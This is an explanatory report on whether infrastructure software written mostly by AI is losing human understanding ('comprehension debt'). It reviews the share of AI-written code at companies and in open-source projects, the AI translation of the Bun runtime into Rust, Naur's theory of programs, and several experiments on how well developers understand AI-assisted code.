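# Loss of human understanding in infrastructure software written mostly by AI

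## Infrastructure software, and how much of it AI writes

Infrastructure software is software that many other programs or services depend on. It includes operating system kernels, which divide a machine's processor, memory and devices among the programs running on it; language runtimes, which execute programs written in a language such as JavaScript; encryption libraries; databases; and the systems cloud companies use to start, configure and shut down the servers they rent out. Customers of a bank or an airline rarely notice any of it until it fails. Somebody then has to find the fault and change the code, usually in a hurry.

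For most of the history of software, people could assume that somebody understood the code well enough to repair it, because a person had written it. AI systems now write most of the new code at some large software companies, and some engineers and researchers worry that fewer and fewer people will understand it that well. How widely that worry applies to infrastructure software depends first on how much of it AI writes. Published figures range from under 1% to over 90%, and much of the difference comes from what each one counts.

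### From a maintainer to a bank's website

Most programs use packages that other people have written, and each package that a program cannot run without is a dependency. Packages have dependencies of their own, so a program also relies on code that its programmers never chose. These indirect dependencies are called transitive dependencies. For example, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists several libraries built into Bun, a JavaScript runtime, including the database SQLite and BoringSSL, Google's offshoot of the encryption library OpenSSL. A company that runs its web service on Bun depends on both, even if no one there knows it.

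Suppose a contributor finds that OpenSSL mishandles a certain kind of malformed certificate. The contributor edits a private copy of the source code and saves the edit as a commit, a recorded set of changes with a short message explaining them. The contributor then opens a pull request, a proposal that the project add the commit to its shared code. Automated tests run on the change. One or more maintainers, the people with authority over the code, read the removed and added lines (the diff), ask questions, perhaps send the change back, and eventually merge it. This reading is called code review, and in many projects it is the only step that requires a second person to understand the change.

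Some weeks later the project publishes a numbered release. Staff or volunteers at a Linux distribution such as Debian build it into a package, sometimes copying just the fix into an older version that their users already run. Our imaginary bank runs the web server nginx on that distribution, and nginx calls OpenSSL whenever a browser opens an encrypted connection. The bank's operations team tries the update on a test machine, installs it on a few live servers, watches for errors and then installs it everywhere, so the contributor's few lines run when a customer logs in. If something breaks, the team rolls back to the previous version.

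Nobody at the bank chose OpenSSL. Knowledge of the change also decreases at each step. The contributor knows why the lines are there, the reviewer has read them, the packager has perhaps read the release notes, and the bank's engineers may have seen only a version number. This is normal, and it works as long as somebody earlier in the chain knows the code.

### The argument in six premises

Spelled out, the worry about AI is an argument with six premises:

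1. AI writes a large and growing share of infrastructure code.
2. People understand such code less well than code they write themselves.
3. The lost understanding is hard to recover from the code later.
4. Few people hold the understanding that does exist.
5. Faults spread through dependencies.
6. Neither tests, proofs nor AI tools can replace human understanding when something new goes wrong.

The conclusion is that a fault in such code will eventually cause a widespread failure that is slow to repair. The failure would spread because so much other software depends on the faulty part, and the people fixing it would first have to work out what the code does and why. "Understanding" here means roughly what the computer scientist Peter Naur called the theory of a program, which includes how it behaves, why it was designed that way and how to change it safely.

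Someone can accept most of these premises and still reject the conclusion. If an AI system could diagnose an unfamiliar failure as well as the best maintainer, it would matter much less that no person could. If someone could rebuild the missing understanding with an afternoon's reading, its loss would delay a repair by only an afternoon. Two of the premises, about how few people know the code and how faults spread, would be just as true or false if people had written all of the code, so the case that AI makes the problem worse has to rest on the other four.

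No single author seems to have put forward all six premises together as a large-scale risk. The closest is *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026), a software architect's essay on a run of outages in November 2026. Woodruff argues that AI has made changes easy to produce, while developers read diffs at about the same speed as ten years ago, so more and more code reaches live systems because it looked all right. In a team of eight where everyone produces three times as much code, review either takes up the whole job or becomes a formality, and Woodruff thinks most teams end up with the formality without deciding to. This argument covers the first two premises fairly directly. Woodruff also acknowledges that nobody can point to an outage caused by AI-written code, and describes the problem as an emerging risk. The six-premise argument goes further, and each additional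 step needs its own evidence.

### What companies count

The highest figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that Claude made over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, as LeMagIT reported in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). This figure covers all code added that month, whatever its purpose. The company also stated that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Unless the engineers used to spend almost no time reading code, they cannot now be reading all of it line by line, because nobody reads 45 times faster than in 2024.

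Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Pichai's full phrase, which Kanchwala (2026) quotes in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, was "AI-generated & approved by engineers", so the figure counts only new code that an engineer approved. It doesn't measure how closely engineers reviewed that code. Google runs one of the largest clouds in the world, so some of this code must be infrastructure software, but the 75% also covers everything else the company builds.

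Other companies' figures look similar but measure something different. *Google CEO Says 75% of New Code Is AI-Generated* reports that Meta's target for 2026 was for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than three quarters of the code they commit. That figure is a goal, and it is a share of engineers, not of code. The same article says that AI generates 65% of new code at Snap, whose main product is a messaging app.

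Microsoft and Amazon, which run the two largest clouds, do not appear to have published a comparable percentage for 2026. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, made an earlier prediction, but that is not a measurement. Amazon seems to have moved away from such counts. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company's revised guidelines for engineers stress results for customers over how much AI the engineers use.

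### What open-source projects record

Anyone can read the history of an open-source project, so outsiders can count AI-written contributions, but only those that are disclosed. Some AI tools add a line to the commit message naming the tool as co-author, some projects ask contributors to tag AI use, and a coding agent (an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input) sometimes commits under its own name. These counts are minimums, because a developer who has an AI write a function and commits it as their own work leaves no trace.

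The lowest minimum estimate comes from RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* RedMonk, a firm of industry analysts, searched the history of fifteen critical projects for the first half of 2026 and found AI markers on a few dozen of roughly 24,000 commits, less than 1%. Nearly half of the projects had none. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (Nesbitt, 2026), a later and much wider count, covers 5,682 repositories (each holds a project's code and its history) behind the most-depended-on packages in sixteen public registries, the catalogues from which programmers install packages. The share for the same six months was 4.13%.

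Most of the gap between the two results comes from the choice of projects. When Nesbitt ran RedMonk's narrower search on the wider set of repositories, he still got 3.57%, against 0.54% on RedMonk's fifteen. RedMonk had favoured projects written in C, an old language used for much of the lowest layer of software, while the wider set has many smaller, newer repositories that companies run. AI use seems to vary a good deal from one part of the infrastructure to another, and these C projects declare the least AI use.

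The share of commits marked as involving AI rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026, with nearly all of the rise in a few months. Commits that name Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as co-author went from 97 in December to 2,037 in March, just after two new Claude models came out. RedMonk warns that a jump like this may partly reflect tools starting to label their commits. Nesbitt found no similar jump for the other tools, which is evidence against a general change in people's willingness to disclose AI use. The total share has stayed around 5% since March, but this is harder to interpret because AI use can keep growing while disclosure does not.

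The marked commits are also concentrated in a few repositories. Of the 3,533 repositories with any activity in the year, 687 had at least one marked commit, and ten supplied 40.8% of the total. Among packages for Microsoft's .NET platform, almost all of the marked commits are in Microsoft's repositories. One of these, the library through which .NET programs control Microsoft's Azure cloud, had 275 commits by coding agents in February and 28 in March. In go-git, a library that lets Go programs work with code repositories, 269 of the year's 731 commits carry a marker. In RedMonk's sample, two projects supplied 71 of the 94 matches that Nesbitt could reproduce. One was OpenSSL, so some declared AI work has already gone into the encryption library on the bank's server.

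The people who handle changes to the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, provide a second kind of evidence: their own judgement. Contributors email their changes, called patches, to the maintainer of the relevant part, and the maintainers pass them up to Linus Torvalds, who started the project. In April 2026, LWN (2026), a news site for kernel developers, found the tag for AI assistance on 105 of the more than 12,000 changes then waiting for version 7.1. By July, the tag was on 706 commits in the first test release of version 7.2, about 5%, according to a reply by Corbet (2026) on the kernel mailing list. Corbet also wrote there that contributors widely neglected the disclosure rule, and added in a discussion of a patch by Brauner (2026) that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches.

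The true share may be well above 5%. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, estimated that a third to a half of the 648 patches for new development in version 7.3 looked AI-driven (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*). This is one person's impression of one part of the kernel, for a later version than the one Corbet counted, but those differences alone probably don't explain a gap of seven to ten times. Kicinski described these patches as low-priority fixes, cleanups and clarifications. If that holds elsewhere, AI is for now mostly patching designs that people made, and its share of commits overstates its share of the kernel's substance.

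Between versions 6.15 and 7.1, the kernel took in some 12,000 to 14,000 commits in each merge window, the period in which Torvalds accepts new work for the next version. For 7.4, in the autumn of 2026, it took in 19,671, and the Linux news site Phoronix attributed the increase to AI, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). Kicinski described the networking maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". They now use several AI models to help review incoming patches, work that a second person used to do, so AI is involved in both writing and reviewing code for part of the kernel. The tags are unlikely to provide better counts, because the maintainers decided in October to stop requiring them, as Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*.

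### A runtime that AI rewrote

Bun is the one clear case of an infrastructure codebase known to be mostly AI-written. Its command-line program gets more than 22 million downloads a month, several hosting companies support it directly, and Claude Code runs on it. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version without AI in about a year, using the programming language Zig. Anthropic bought the project in December 2025, and in May 2026 Sumner had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of it, excluding comments, into Rust. Rust's compiler rejects whole classes of memory errors that had been causing crashes in Bun.

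By Sumner's account, the work began with about three hours of conversation with Claude on how to map patterns in the old language onto the new one. Claude turned this into a written guide. Other instances of Claude then translated 1,448 files, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at the peak. Two more instances reviewed each piece. They were shown only the diff and told to assume it was wrong and find out how. Sumner watched the process, read its output for signs of trouble, and fixed problems by changing the instructions rather than correcting the code by hand. The process added over a million lines in 11 days. The team merged them on 14 May, as heise reported in *AI Porting*.

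No person could have reviewed that much code in that time, and Sumner does not claim that anyone did. The confidence to merge it came from the reviewing instances and from a test suite of a million checks that the team had built for the old version. RedMonk treats Bun as a project that has gone from human to machine authorship and asks whether it is an outlier or the new norm, and on the evidence so far it is an outlier.

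Bun is also an unusual example of the software the argument is about. Sumner asked for a translation that would follow the old code closely, file by file, partly so that the team could still maintain it afterwards. The Rust version keeps the architecture that people worked out over five years, and those people still work on the project. The translation did not include the libraries inside Bun, such as SQLite and BoringSSL. So AI wrote most of Bun's code but did not design it, and a team that knew the Zig version presumably knows a good deal about the Rust one. A runtime that AI had designed from scratch, and that nobody had known in another form, would be a much better test of the argument, but no such runtime seems to be in wide use.

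### New code and the code already running

Almost all of these percentages are shares of new work, but most of the software that runs today is older. At the end of the merge window for 7.4, the kernel had 31.4 million lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines. Nearly half a million of those lines, or about 1.6%, were added during the window, by Phoronix's count as quoted by Slashdot. Even if AI had written all of them, more than 98% of the kernel would still be older than that autumn, and people wrote nearly all of that older code. The count is a net increase, which leaves out new lines that replaced old ones, so the true turnover is somewhat higher, but not by enough to change the conclusion for the kernel as a whole.

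Age protects code less than this suggests, though. Bun's half a million lines were written over five years and replaced by a translation in 11 days. Sumner notes that rewrites used to be a terrible idea, and that this one would have taken a small team a full year without fixes or features. If translation is now that quick, old code stays human-written only where its maintainers want it to. A small patch can also have a large effect if it changes code that everything else calls.

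The first premise is therefore partly true. Every series of figures shows that the share of code written by AI is growing. That share is large in new code at Anthropic and Google, and quite possibly in new patches to some parts of the Linux kernel. For the open-source packages that other software depends on most, the only firm figure is a minimum of about 5% of recent commits. The true share could be several times higher, but nobody could prove it. One well-known runtime is mostly AI-written, but the infrastructure in service at the end of 2026 as a whole is not, so to that extent the argument is about a situation that is still to come. The biggest unknown is the private code that runs the large clouds. A failure there would have the widest effects, and outsiders can't measure how much of the code AI wrote.

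## What it means to understand a program, and what comprehension debt is

AI wrote most of the code in Bun, but that doesn't determine whether people understand it. Someone can read every line of a program and still change it badly. Several recent writers on AI-written code explain this using Naur's essay *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). Naur argued that programmers mainly produce knowledge in their own heads, and that the program text and documentation are secondary and carry only part of that knowledge.

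### Naur's theory of a program

In Naur's first example, one group of programmers (group A) had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and got the annotated program text, extensive written design discussion and personal advice from group A. When group A reviewed group B's plans, it saw at once that several major ones ignored facilities that the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. Group B had instead planned patches that would have wrecked the compiler's simple and powerful design. Group A could suggest easy solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it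 useless.

His other example is closer to what happens in an outage. A company sold a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production, and a group of its programmers installed the system at each site and diagnosed its faults. They had worked on it full time for several years, since it was being designed. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had the documentation and full guidance from the company, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the company's own group solved easily.

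Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, a person has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, answer questions about it and argue about it. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, for example, a person must know that force equals mass times acceleration, see how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise other cases like them. Naur thought that no set of rules could capture this sense of which cases are alike, any more than rules can capture what makes two faces similar, so he thought documentation could never be enough.

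By his account, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond anything in its documentation:

1. Explain how each part of the program relates to the world outside it.
2. Explain why each part is the way it is.
3. Work out how best to change the program when someone needs it to do something new.

Suppose a cloud company's control system waits 30 seconds before it treats a silent server as dead and starts a replacement. The code contains only the number 30. A programmer with the theory knows that the network switches in the data centres take up to 20 seconds to restart, and that healthy servers go silent during a restart. They can also explain why the wait belongs in the monitoring code and not in the code that starts replacements. If a customer wants its databases replaced faster, they can judge whether to shorten the wait for everyone or extend an existing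 setting. Someone who saw only the number could cut it to 10, and the change could pass every test but make the system replace thousands of healthy servers the next time a switch restarted.

Naur described a program as alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and dead once that team dissolves. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results. Its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. To keep a program alive, new programmers must learn its theory by working closely with people who already have it, much as people learn a musical instrument under a teacher.

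Naur first says that a new team reviving a dead program from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". A few lines later he says only that revival is costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original, so the team would usually do better to discard the code and start again. His two examples, anecdotes from his own experience or from people involved, support only the weaker claim. They show that good documentation failed to convey the design to motivated programmers, but not that those programmers could never have worked it out. He also gives no figures for how long that would have taken, which the argument about infrastructure depends on.

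Naur assumed that somebody had a program's theory to begin with. If an AI agent writes a program and nobody studies it, no team has ever had its theory, so in his terms the program was never alive, however well it runs. He would probably have said that the agent had no theory either, since he thought of theories as bound to human beings. But Ryle's test concerns what someone can do, and an AI system that could explain, justify and sensibly change a program might pass it.

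### What a team knows between them

On most teams, no one person has the whole theory. Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, stresses in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* that software development never required one person to have it. A team needs enough shared understanding to make changes safely. In the invented cloud company, one engineer might know about the 30-second wait and another about the code that starts replacements. What each doesn't know does no harm while they can ask each other. According to *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, by Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), the problem starts when nobody else on the team can fill a gap in one person's knowledge.

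This arrangement depends on people knowing whom to ask. Storey counts losing track of who knows what as a warning sign in itself, particularly when team members increasingly ask an AI system individually instead of asking each other. Someone on the team may still have the knowledge, but an engineer who gets an alert at night can't use it without knowing whom to call.

In a blog post, Storey describes the theory as spread over people, documentation, tests, conversations, tools and, increasingly, AI agents, whereas Naur held that documents could never contain it. If Storey is right, losing a team is less final than Naur thought, provided that the documents and tests are good enough for others to rebuild the theory from them.

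### Where the term comes from

Comprehension debt is the gap between what a team understands of its software and what it needs to understand to maintain it. The team gets working code now but later has to spend time working out what the code does. Many writers call this cognitive debt. Some use "comprehension debt" for an individual's gap and "cognitive debt" for a team's, but many others use the terms interchangeably.

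*Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) credits Jason Gorman, the founder of Codemanship, with introducing the term "comprehension debt" in a blog post of 30 September 2025. Gorman's short definition, quoted in the post *Comprehension Debt* (jduncan, 2025), is that the debt occurs "when teams produce code faster than they can understand it". The term "cognitive debt" was also in use by 8 October 2025, when Willison (2025) reproduced a passage by the programmer Simon Højberg about the cognitive debt of coding with language models.

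That second name caught on after Storey published a blog post about it on 9 February 2026. The post drew on Naur and described a team of students on an entrepreneurship course. By week seven or eight, they could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code and hurried design, but when Storey talked it through with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together. Addy Osmani, a software engineer, retold the story a month later and added, in *Comprehension Debt* (2026), that this kind of debt creates false confidence because the code looks tidy and the tests pass. The student team has become the standard example, but it is a single case, diagnosed by the team's own teacher.

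Osmani defines comprehension debt as the gap between how much code exists and how much of it any human genuinely understands. By that measure, every unread line adds to the debt, even in a script nobody will run again. Measuring the debt against what the team needs to know would leave out that script, but nobody can say exactly what a team will need to know in advance. The size of the debt therefore becomes clear only when a change or a failure tests what the team knows.

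### Technical debt, intent debt and lost skill

Since the early 1990s, programmers have used "technical debt" to mean the future work caused by shortcuts in the code. Storey's model places technical debt in the code and adds two other kinds, cognitive debt in people and intent debt in the written record. Intent debt means that nobody has properly recorded the software's goals, its constraints and the reasons for its design.

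The cloud company would have technical debt if its programmers had copied the 30-second wait into five files, so that anyone changing it had to find all five. It would have intent debt if nobody had written down that the wait gives switches time to restart, and comprehension debt if nobody on the team could predict what a shorter wait would do. A team can have any of these without the others. Naur's group B had well-structured code and thorough documentation but still didn't understand the compiler.

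The three debts also make each other worse. Newcomers struggle to understand a system whose purpose nobody recorded, people who don't understand a system change it badly, and messy code is harder to understand. Programmers can clean up code years later, but they may never recover the reason for a decision if nobody noted it at the time. Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt, by tidying code and writing tests, while the other two grow. A company's code would then look better every year while its team understood less of it. This prediction is plausible, but Storey offers no measurements to support it.

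*Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) gives a small example of intent debt from Storey's own work. In one evening of AI-assisted programming, Storey made more than 20 commits to a tool for recording design decisions, but recorded none of the new decisions in it. A check the next day found that one of them contradicted the written record. Storey writes that a collaborator who joined that day would have read the opposite of what the code did.

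Loss of skill is a different problem from comprehension debt, which concerns a team's understanding of a particular program. A person's skill carries over from one program to another, but an excellent engineer who joined the cloud company tomorrow would have no idea why the wait is 30 seconds. The two problems can worsen each other, though, because a developer who gets less practice at reading code will take longer to understand any of it. Ahmad also distinguishes comprehension debt from uneven knowledge. A team in which only one engineer understands everything is fragile, but its understanding may be sufficient for now. Storey, however, lists dependence on one or two people among the signs of cognitive debt. Ahmad's distinction is more useful for the argument about infrastructure, which has separate premises about how well people understand AI-written code and how few of them understand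 it.

### Old code, borrowed code and unread code

The definition also covers code written by people. Some banks still run systems that programmers wrote decades ago in COBOL, a business language from around 1960. If the people who knew such a system have retired and the bank has to change it, the bank has a large comprehension debt. An undated practitioner's article, *50% Faster Code, 0% Better Understanding*, treats this as a different problem, because somebody once understood the old code, whereas AI-written code may start out with nobody understanding it. An engineer who has to fix either kind of system right away faces the same kind of gap, but the gap does arise differently, and that probably affects how easily a team can close it. Unlike a month-old program, an old system may have former programmers who are still reachable, and decades of use have shown what it does under most conditions.

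A library from another organisation is the opposite case. The imaginary bank's engineers don't know how OpenSSL checks a certificate, but they don't need to as long as its maintainers do, so they have no comprehension debt for it. If those maintainers gave up the project, the bank would need to know far more, even though the code hadn't changed. A company therefore can't tell how much comprehension debt it has just by looking at its own staff and code, because the amount depends partly on people outside it.

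People worry most about clean AI-written code that nobody has read. How much comprehension debt it creates depends on what the code is for. A prototype that the team will throw away next week creates hardly any, but the part of a database that recovers data after a crash creates a lot, even if the code is excellent. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) makes the general point that a team can use AI heavily and have little debt if it checks, explains and maintains the code it gets, while a single opaque but critical component can create a great deal. The share of code that AI writes, which is what companies report, is therefore a poor guide to how much comprehension debt they have.

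### A team that reads 12,000 lines a week

A simple calculation shows how quickly unread code could pile up. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from a real team. Suppose that coding agents add 20,000 lines a week to a system and that eight engineers each spend five hours a week reading the new code, at 300 lines an hour:

8 engineers × 5 hours × 300 lines = 12,000 lines read per week

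20,000 − 12,000 = 8,000 lines left unread per week

8,000 × 52 weeks = 416,000 lines left unread after a year

A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) said that a week's commits used to be a few hundred lines and were now 10,000 or 20,000.

Because the backlog is the difference between two large numbers, modest changes in either have a big effect. If the engineers read 400 lines an hour, the yearly total halves to 208,000. If the agents write 30,000 lines a week instead of 20,000, it more than doubles, to 936,000. To keep up with 20,000, each engineer would have to read for eight hours and twenty minutes a week, which is demanding but possible. The calculation assumes that only one person reads each line. If the team wants two people to know every part, the same reading time covers 6,000 new lines a week and leaves 728,000 unread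 in a year.

The most important assumption, though, is that the team needs to understand every line. If only a quarter of the new code is in places where a mistake would be serious or where someone will soon have to make changes, that is 5,000 lines a week, which the team can read with time to spare, provided it knows which quarter to read. The next most important assumption is that reading a line once means understanding it. Osmani doubts this, noting that engineers approve code they don't fully understand, and even those who do understand it will later forget some of it or leave. The total is also too high because it counts lines that later changes delete or replace. The figure of 416,000 unread lines could therefore overstate comprehension debt several times over or, if the engineers are only skimming, understate it.

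### What developers and students report

Tavantzis and colleagues collected blog posts, company articles and similar writing about the problem, published between February 2025 and September 2026. They found 135 candidates and kept 76, of which 58 were articles by practitioners. These accounts often describe code that works and passes its tests, so everything seems fine until somebody has to change or explain it. Developers report that they can't explain how a function they merged works, and some avoid parts of a system they no longer trust. One writer contrasts a ten-minute fix when someone understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does, but Tavantzis and colleagues cite no particular incident to support these times. Others say that code review used to be a conversation between developers and is now mostly validating generated code, so less knowledge passes between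 people.

Ahmad studied people with much less experience, 207 undergraduates on a course at Karlstad University in Sweden. They worked in teams of four to six for eight weeks on an app with features such as mood tracking and step counting. They could use AI as they liked, and they wrote 621 ungraded diary entries. Ahmad found four ways in which they built up comprehension debt. They pasted in code without understanding it. They took suggestions from tools that had no access to the rest of the project, and then struggled to make them fit. They got out of the habit of working things out for themselves, and they failed to spot wrong answers because they didn't know enough to check them. One student found that the AI's code worked well at first, but that even its basic syntax was hard to follow when it needed changing. Other students used the same tools to learn. They asked for explanations,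 or rewrote the AI's code until they understood it, and only then added it to the project.

Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, most of them at large technology companies, and surveyed 80 more. These professionals often knew they were accepting code they didn't understand. Interviewees described letting code in because it worked, and putting off understanding it because they had to keep moving. "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," one of them said. Another, speaking about the amount of code to read, said that "people have started to give up". One participant expected the distrust of AI-generated code to fade, as it did with compilers when programmers stopped checking their output.

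Lyu and colleagues define comprehension debt as understanding that a team knowingly defers, while Osmani thinks it usually builds up without anyone deciding to let it. Both could be right, because a developer may knowingly skip one review while a manager may not know that the whole team has been skipping reviews for months.

These accounts show that the problem exists and what it is like, but not how common it is. Tavantzis and colleagues searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", which developers who use agents every day and understand the results have little reason to write. They acknowledge this and deliberately give no frequencies. The accounts they collected are also not entirely independent, since publication peaked the month after Storey's first post, many of the sources respond to it, and Storey is a co-author of the review. Ahmad covers a single course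 and doesn't say how many students followed each pattern. Lyu and colleagues chose people who build agents for a living and probably use them more than most. None of the three studies focused on the maintainers of kernels, databases or encryption libraries. To find out how common the problem is among them, researchers would have to test randomly chosen maintainers on randomly chosen pieces of code.

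### How much understanding is enough

One objection is that nobody ever understood all of this software. Developers have always called libraries they hadn't read and copied answers they only half understood. In *Since the world-wide phone system nobody knows how the whole system works*, Tanglao (2026) draws on a post by Lorin Hochstein to trace this incomplete understanding back at least to the analogue telephone network. That network was useful for decades, so incomplete understanding can't be a disaster in itself.

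All of this is true, but it counts only against the claim that people must understand everything. They need to understand enough for the next task. Geoffrey Litt applies this standard to people who work with coding agents. In a talk that Willison (2026) describes, he says they should "understand to participate", meaning that they should know the code well enough to keep contributing to the work. Tavantzis and colleagues take a similar view, and look for cases where a team understands less than its work requires. By this standard, the telephone network was fine as long as the company could find someone who knew any given part.

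Phoenix (2026) makes a stronger form of the objection in *Comprehension Debt Is Refinanceable*, arguing that a team hardly has a debt if it can quickly rebuild its understanding whenever it needs to. This follows from the definition, and it's a good reason to measure the debt by the time a team would need to catch up rather than the number of unread lines. But whether AI tools let teams catch up that quickly is a factual question.

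"Enough for the next task" is also a more demanding standard for infrastructure software than for most other programs. A team adding a feature to a website chooses its next task and can spend a day reading the code first. A team that runs a cloud control system may have to fix an unforeseen failure in code that nobody has touched for a year, while customers are offline. The team can't predict which part will fail, so it needs to be able to reach someone who understands each critical part. AI makes this harder only if developers who work with it end up knowing less about the code than if they had written it themselves. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) set out to test this by experiment.

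## How well developers understand code an AI wrote for them

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, by Julian Oertel, Jil Klünder and Regina Hebig (November 2026), describes an experiment in which 35 people each wrote one small piece of code unaided and another with an AI chat, then looked for errors that the researchers had planted in both. This is a fairly direct test of the second premise, that people understand AI-written code less well than code they write themselves. Other experiments have tested what people learn about a new library or an unfamiliar codebase while an AI helps them, or have compared different kinds of AI tools.

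### Finding planted errors

The participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew at least some Java. Each of the three tasks called for a single Java method, a named block of code that does one job. One method removed the last line break from text, one turned a percentage into a grade, and one calculated an invoice. Each participant did one task unaided and one with the AI chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied the order and which task went with which condition.

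Participants read each task's description before learning whether they could use the AI for it. The researchers told them the experiment was about code quality and efficiency, so they had no special reason to study the code. Each method had to pass a prepared set of tests. An experimenter then planted four errors in each method the participant had produced, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. The errors included off-by-one numbers, reversed conditions and a minus in place of a plus. Participants had to find the errors by reading the code, without AI or any other help.

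Oertel and colleagues measured comprehension by having people find errors in code, because a reader can spot an error only by noticing that the code doesn't do what it should. Readers with a better mental model of the code should find more errors and find them faster. The task is also easy to score and the same for all three kinds of code. It partly resembles repairing a failed system, although an engineer in an outage can also run the code and read its logs.

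| | Own code | Code made with the AI chat | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Modelled time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Wrong markings, as a share of all markings | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

After adjustment for differences between people, tasks and task order, participants were about 22% faster on their own code than on the code they had made with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to about 38%, so the experiment gives reasonable evidence of a gap but leaves its size very uncertain.

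People also understood the AI-assisted code much better than code they had never seen. In modelled time, they were about five sixths of the way from their result on unseen code to their result on code they had written themselves. In the share of errors found, they were about three fifths of the way, though this comparison is slightly unfair because the unseen code had an extra error. They evidently learned a good deal from prompting the AI, reading its answers and getting the result to pass the tests.

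AI cut the average writing time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds, but participants spent half a minute longer checking the code. They also missed 20% of the errors in the AI-assisted code, compared with 11.5% in their own. In an encryption library, one missed error could easily outweigh the ten minutes saved.

The experiment was very different from work on infrastructure software. A single method fits on a screen, so a participant who understood none of it could still work it out in a few minutes. The AI was Qwen3-32B, a small model that the researchers ran on their own equipment with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. In ten trial runs, it never solved the grading task on the first attempt from the description alone. Participants who had to correct it may have learned more about the code than they would have with a model that made no mistakes.

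Participants were also tested soon after writing the code, when they could still remember it. They credited memory for 59.3% of the errors they found in their own code and 34.3% of those in the AI-assisted code. Part of the gap is therefore a difference in recall, which would probably shrink over the following months as people forgot both kinds of code. Understanding why the code is structured as it is might last longer, but the experiment didn't test that.

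### Learning a library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI help stops developers learning a tool they are using for the first time. The 52 participants, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years, had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz about Trio, without using AI.

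The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. That is about three quarters of a standard deviation, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap (p = 0.01). The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent several minutes writing their questions to the AI.

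The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, since people without AI ran into more errors and learned about the library by fixing them. The quiz covered the library rather than the participants' own programs, so the experiment's evidence is more about lost skill than about comprehension debt. The debugging result is still a concern for infrastructure, because somebody has to debug a system when it fails.

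### Changing an existing codebase

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to maintenance work in *Faster but Not Wiser*. Fifteen graduate students added two features to an unfamiliar sports web application of 3,818 lines, with 30 minutes for each feature. They added the first without AI and the second with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. After each feature, they answered eight questions about the code, such as what would happen if someone removed a particular block.

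With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the work in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. Their comprehension scores barely changed, at 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, and the difference was not statistically significant. One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored only 5 of 15 points for comprehension.

This result comes from too few people to rule out a moderate loss or gain. Every student also used Copilot second, after half an hour in the same codebase, which could have raised their second score. The score wasn't higher, possibly because Copilot reduced what they learned or because they were tired. The result still shows that working code was a poor sign of whether a student understood it.

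In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (2026), Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues asked 21 students to add user registration to a larger codebase, an online shop with 234 front-end files and 13 server files. The task required changing at least five files. Eleven students could use ChatGPT, and the other ten could use only ordinary web resources. The students then sketched how the system fitted together and answered multiple-choice questions about it. Finally, they tried to add a login feature without outside help.

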